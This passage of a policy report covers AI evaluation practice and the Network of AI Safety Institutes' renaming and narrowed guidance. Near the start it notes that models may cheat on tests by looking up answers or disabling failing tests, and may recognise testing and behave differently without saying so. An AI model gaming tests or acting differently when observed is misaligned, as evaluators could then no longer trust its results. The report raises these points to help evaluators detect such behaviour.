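Evaluators also have to report the settings that affect the score, including the temperature, how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which company's servers run it, whether its safeguards are on, and how many attempts it gets. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The average is more useful to a business that needs reliable results, and the ten-attempt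 figure is more useful to a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

The remaining steps are closer to ordinary software engineering. Evaluators should number the versions of their code, start with small runs, and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. They should then check the whole evaluation for errors. A model may have cheated by finding the answers online or disabling a test it was failing. The company hosting it may have served a degraded version, which evaluators can often detect by comparing early results with published scores.

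Evaluators should also report any sign that a model recognised it was being tested, because it might behave differently in real use. The document warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

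## Why did the Network drop "safety" from its name, and did its work change?

The members announced the Network's new name in December 2025, five months after some of them had blocked an earlier attempt to change it. The official reason was a "re-focus" on the science of measurement, but politics probably played a larger part. Since then, the Network's published work has narrowed from tests of whether models behave dangerously to advice on running ordinary benchmarks, although the members plan to return to some of the harder subjects.

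### The British precedent

The UK was the first member to drop "safety". On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

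Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the sentence about bias. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the change by saying that the institute had focused on security from the start.

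Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that the government risked leaving many harms to people and society unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of the renamed institute investigating the risks of using advanced models in defence, but feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would be used to approve such systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced one with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release.

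### Refusal in Vancouver, agreement in San Diego

When the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, they also discussed renaming it. The head of the South Korean institute told the news service MLex that some members opposed the proposal and it failed (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members did agree that their governments' diverging approaches should not stop them from collaborating. The UK was already due to take over the leadership from the US after November, so the members had planned that change before they agreed on a new name.

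In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, attributes the failed proposal to the US and the UK. The paper also quotes the South Korean director's response to the new British and American policies: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

Her article appeared on 18 November, less than three weeks before the members confirmed the new name at their San Diego meeting. Hersey and Yoo (2025) first reported the new name on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, citing a draft document. The UK institute issued its statement the same day, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the UK Government published its press release on 9 December. Some later accounts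 wrongly date the renaming to February 2026, probably because UK AISI and NIST both published the members' areas of agreement under the new name that month.

The UK Government attributed the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director, argued that governments need a global approach to evaluating advanced AI because companies develop and deploy it globally.

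These are good reasons to have a Network, but they don't explain why "safety" was dropped from its name. The word appears in the press release only as part of the old name, and "risk" does not appear at all. The government also did not explain what persuaded the members who had objected in July.

The UK became "Network Coordinator", a more modest title than chair, which the US had held. The role does not appear to carry any authority over the other members. In February, UK AISI referred to its role as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests that another member may take over later. It also promised to lead work that year to turn the San Diego discussions into more detailed guidance.

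### Most members kept the word

Australia announced an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years, on 25 November 2025, about two weeks before the Network dropped "safety" from its name. Most of the other members have also kept the word.

| Member | Body | "Safety" in its name |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes, since November 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Yes |
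| European Union | AI Office | Never |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Never in English, but the French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Until February 2025 |
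| United States | CAISSI | Until June 2025 |

The old name had become slightly inaccurate because four of the ten bodies did not have "safety" in their English names. But only the UK and the US had dropped the word. They were the Network's incoming and outgoing leaders, so the new name probably reflects their preferences more than a change of mind among all ten.

### What the members left out

The Network's work before and after the renaming is hard to compare fairly, because the 2024 mission statement set out everything the members hoped to do, while the July 2026 best practice document covers one subject. Still, the members had set four priorities, and there is now some evidence on each.

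| Priority in 2024 | What the members planned | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Published work mainly about methods of evaluation |
| Testing | Develop common practices, possibly through joint exercises | Three exercises, the last published in July 2025 |
| Guidance | Develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting results | One best practice document, which excludes interpretation |
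| Inclusion | Help countries at all levels of development take part | Same ten members, with Kenya the only one from Africa |

The clearest change is in testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no published joint exercise after the one on agents, so all three published exercises took place before the renaming. The members may have run tests since then without publishing them.

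In the best practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several kinds of evaluation as out of scope:

- **Red-teaming**, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion extends to automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.
- **Agentic evaluations**, including tests of long tasks.
- **Propensity evaluations**, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can.
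- **Human uplift studies**, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. Governments can use them to find out whether a chatbot would make it easier to build a weapon.
- **Expert capability assessments**, in which specialists judge whether a model can do professional work.
- **Open-world evaluations**, which the members describe as an emerging field.

These omissions matter for safety because governments need information that capability tests alone cannot provide. A high score on a chemistry benchmark suggests that a model knows a lot of chemistry, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a poisoner, whether its safeguards would prevent that, or whether the poisoner would do better with the model than without it.

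The members also left out safeguards and agents, the two subjects on which they had the most experience. They had tested safeguards in their second joint exercise and agents in their third. They chose to start with automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run those first, and referred readers to other organisations' work on agents and uplift studies. This was a reasonable way to help beginners, and it also meant that the Network's first guidance avoided most of the subjects on which governments might disagree.

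The members' approach to risk also changed, though less. In their 2024 statement on risk assessment, they wanted assessors to connect a model's abilities to actual harms. By February 2026, whether evaluations should use "risk models" to make that connection was an open question. UK AISI explained that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. That is true, and an evaluation is narrower than a risk assessment, but the question shows how far the discussion had moved towards measurement for its own sake.

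The stated purpose has changed too. The 2026 document is meant to help businesses and governments "assess how to best adopt AI", and one of its examples is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. It still covers misuse, giving the risk of cyberattacks as a possible reason for an evaluation.

The Network was already weak on inclusion before it changed its name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models, while there is no documented record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. In the third exercise, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) described plans for a separate Global South network on AI safety and evaluation to fill the gap left by a Network "mainly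 focusing on the Global North".

Two statements suggest that the narrowing may be temporary. According to the document, the omitted areas "may be addressed in future publications". UK AISI made a firmer promise about agents, which it singled out after the Seoul meeting, but made no similar promise about red-teaming, propensity or uplift.

### A retreat from safety?

Rachovitsa makes the fullest case that the renamings are a retreat. She argues that Britain gave up a long commitment to AI safety to align itself with Washington, and that the two governments were erasing the field's vocabulary and expertise. The UK institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials, and NIST had told scientists working with the US institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. She worries that harms remain "speculative"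 if nobody studies them, so a government that funds research only on proven risks may never find the others.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, links the British and American renamings to the changing names of the international AI summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. According to the paper, each change had its own cause, but all were part of a move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

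*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the US had withdrawn from joint testing. This was too pessimistic, since the members met again and completed their guidance three months later. Sources also disagree about how many joint testing exercises the US missed. Rachovitsa says it missed the second and third, while *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts only the third. The published report on the second exercise's language tests supports Rachovitsa, but that exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the US may have joined.

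The critics mean different things by "safety". Birtwistle and Dudfield were worried about bias and other social harms, while *Position* is about catastrophic risk. The British institute's move to "security" gave up the concern with social harms but kept much of the concern with catastrophic risk. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes the same division at a February 2026 meeting on AI governance. One participant there complained of a "tyranny of small differences" between people who agreed on preventing harm but not on which harms came first.

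### The case for a technical name

That disagreement is also the best argument for the new name. Ten governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if they disagree about whether bias, cyberattacks or human extinction is the most important problem. Participants at the February meeting also preferred practical collaboration to waiting for a shared definition, but they wanted it to focus on harms that communities already experience. The Network's 2026 guidance does not focus on those harms.

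The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* cites continued American membership of the Network as one of several signs that the Trump administration had not abandoned the substance of AI safety. Because the term "AI safety" has become politically contentious, it advises Europeans to present cooperation with Washington as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and suggests the Network as one place to do this. In *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*, BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, connects the new name to governments' growing demand for standardised testing.

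It is less clear that the Network needed a new name to keep the US as a member. The US attended the Vancouver meeting under the old name, and it was still a member and host five months after the other members had refused to change the name. A second refusal might have had worse consequences, but there is no public evidence that the US threatened to leave.

Politics is still the more convincing explanation for the name change. Beaumont's and Narayan's reasons would have applied equally well in July, when some members opposed the change, and the only two members that had dropped the word from their own names were the ones that reportedly proposed dropping it from the Network's. The case that the Network's work retreated from safety is weaker. Its first exercise, under the old name and a Democratic president, used school mathematics and reading comprehension, so a preference for uncontroversial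 tests is not new. The gap in joint testing since July 2025 is more troubling than the name change.

### How the new name hides the old Network

The renaming has made it harder to notice that the Network still exists. The old name appears only once in each of the February 2026 statement, the July 2026 document and UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, after the word "formerly". Someone who searches for "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" will therefore find much more material from 2024 and 2025 than from 2026, and could easily conclude that the group had stopped working.

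The new name is also now applied to some older work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates from 17 July 2025, but since an update in June 2026 it has attributed the exercise to the "International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", a name that did not exist when the members did the work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) credits the joint testing to the Network under its new name and gives the old one only in a note. A reader who misses the note could mistake the Network for a new organisation.

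Some experts still use the old term. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) refer to "AI safety institutes" in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, where they summarise a July 2026 discussion. News about other bodies adds to the confusion. The National (2026) reported that a Biden-era organisation had dropped "safety" from its name, but this was NIST's consortium, not the Network.
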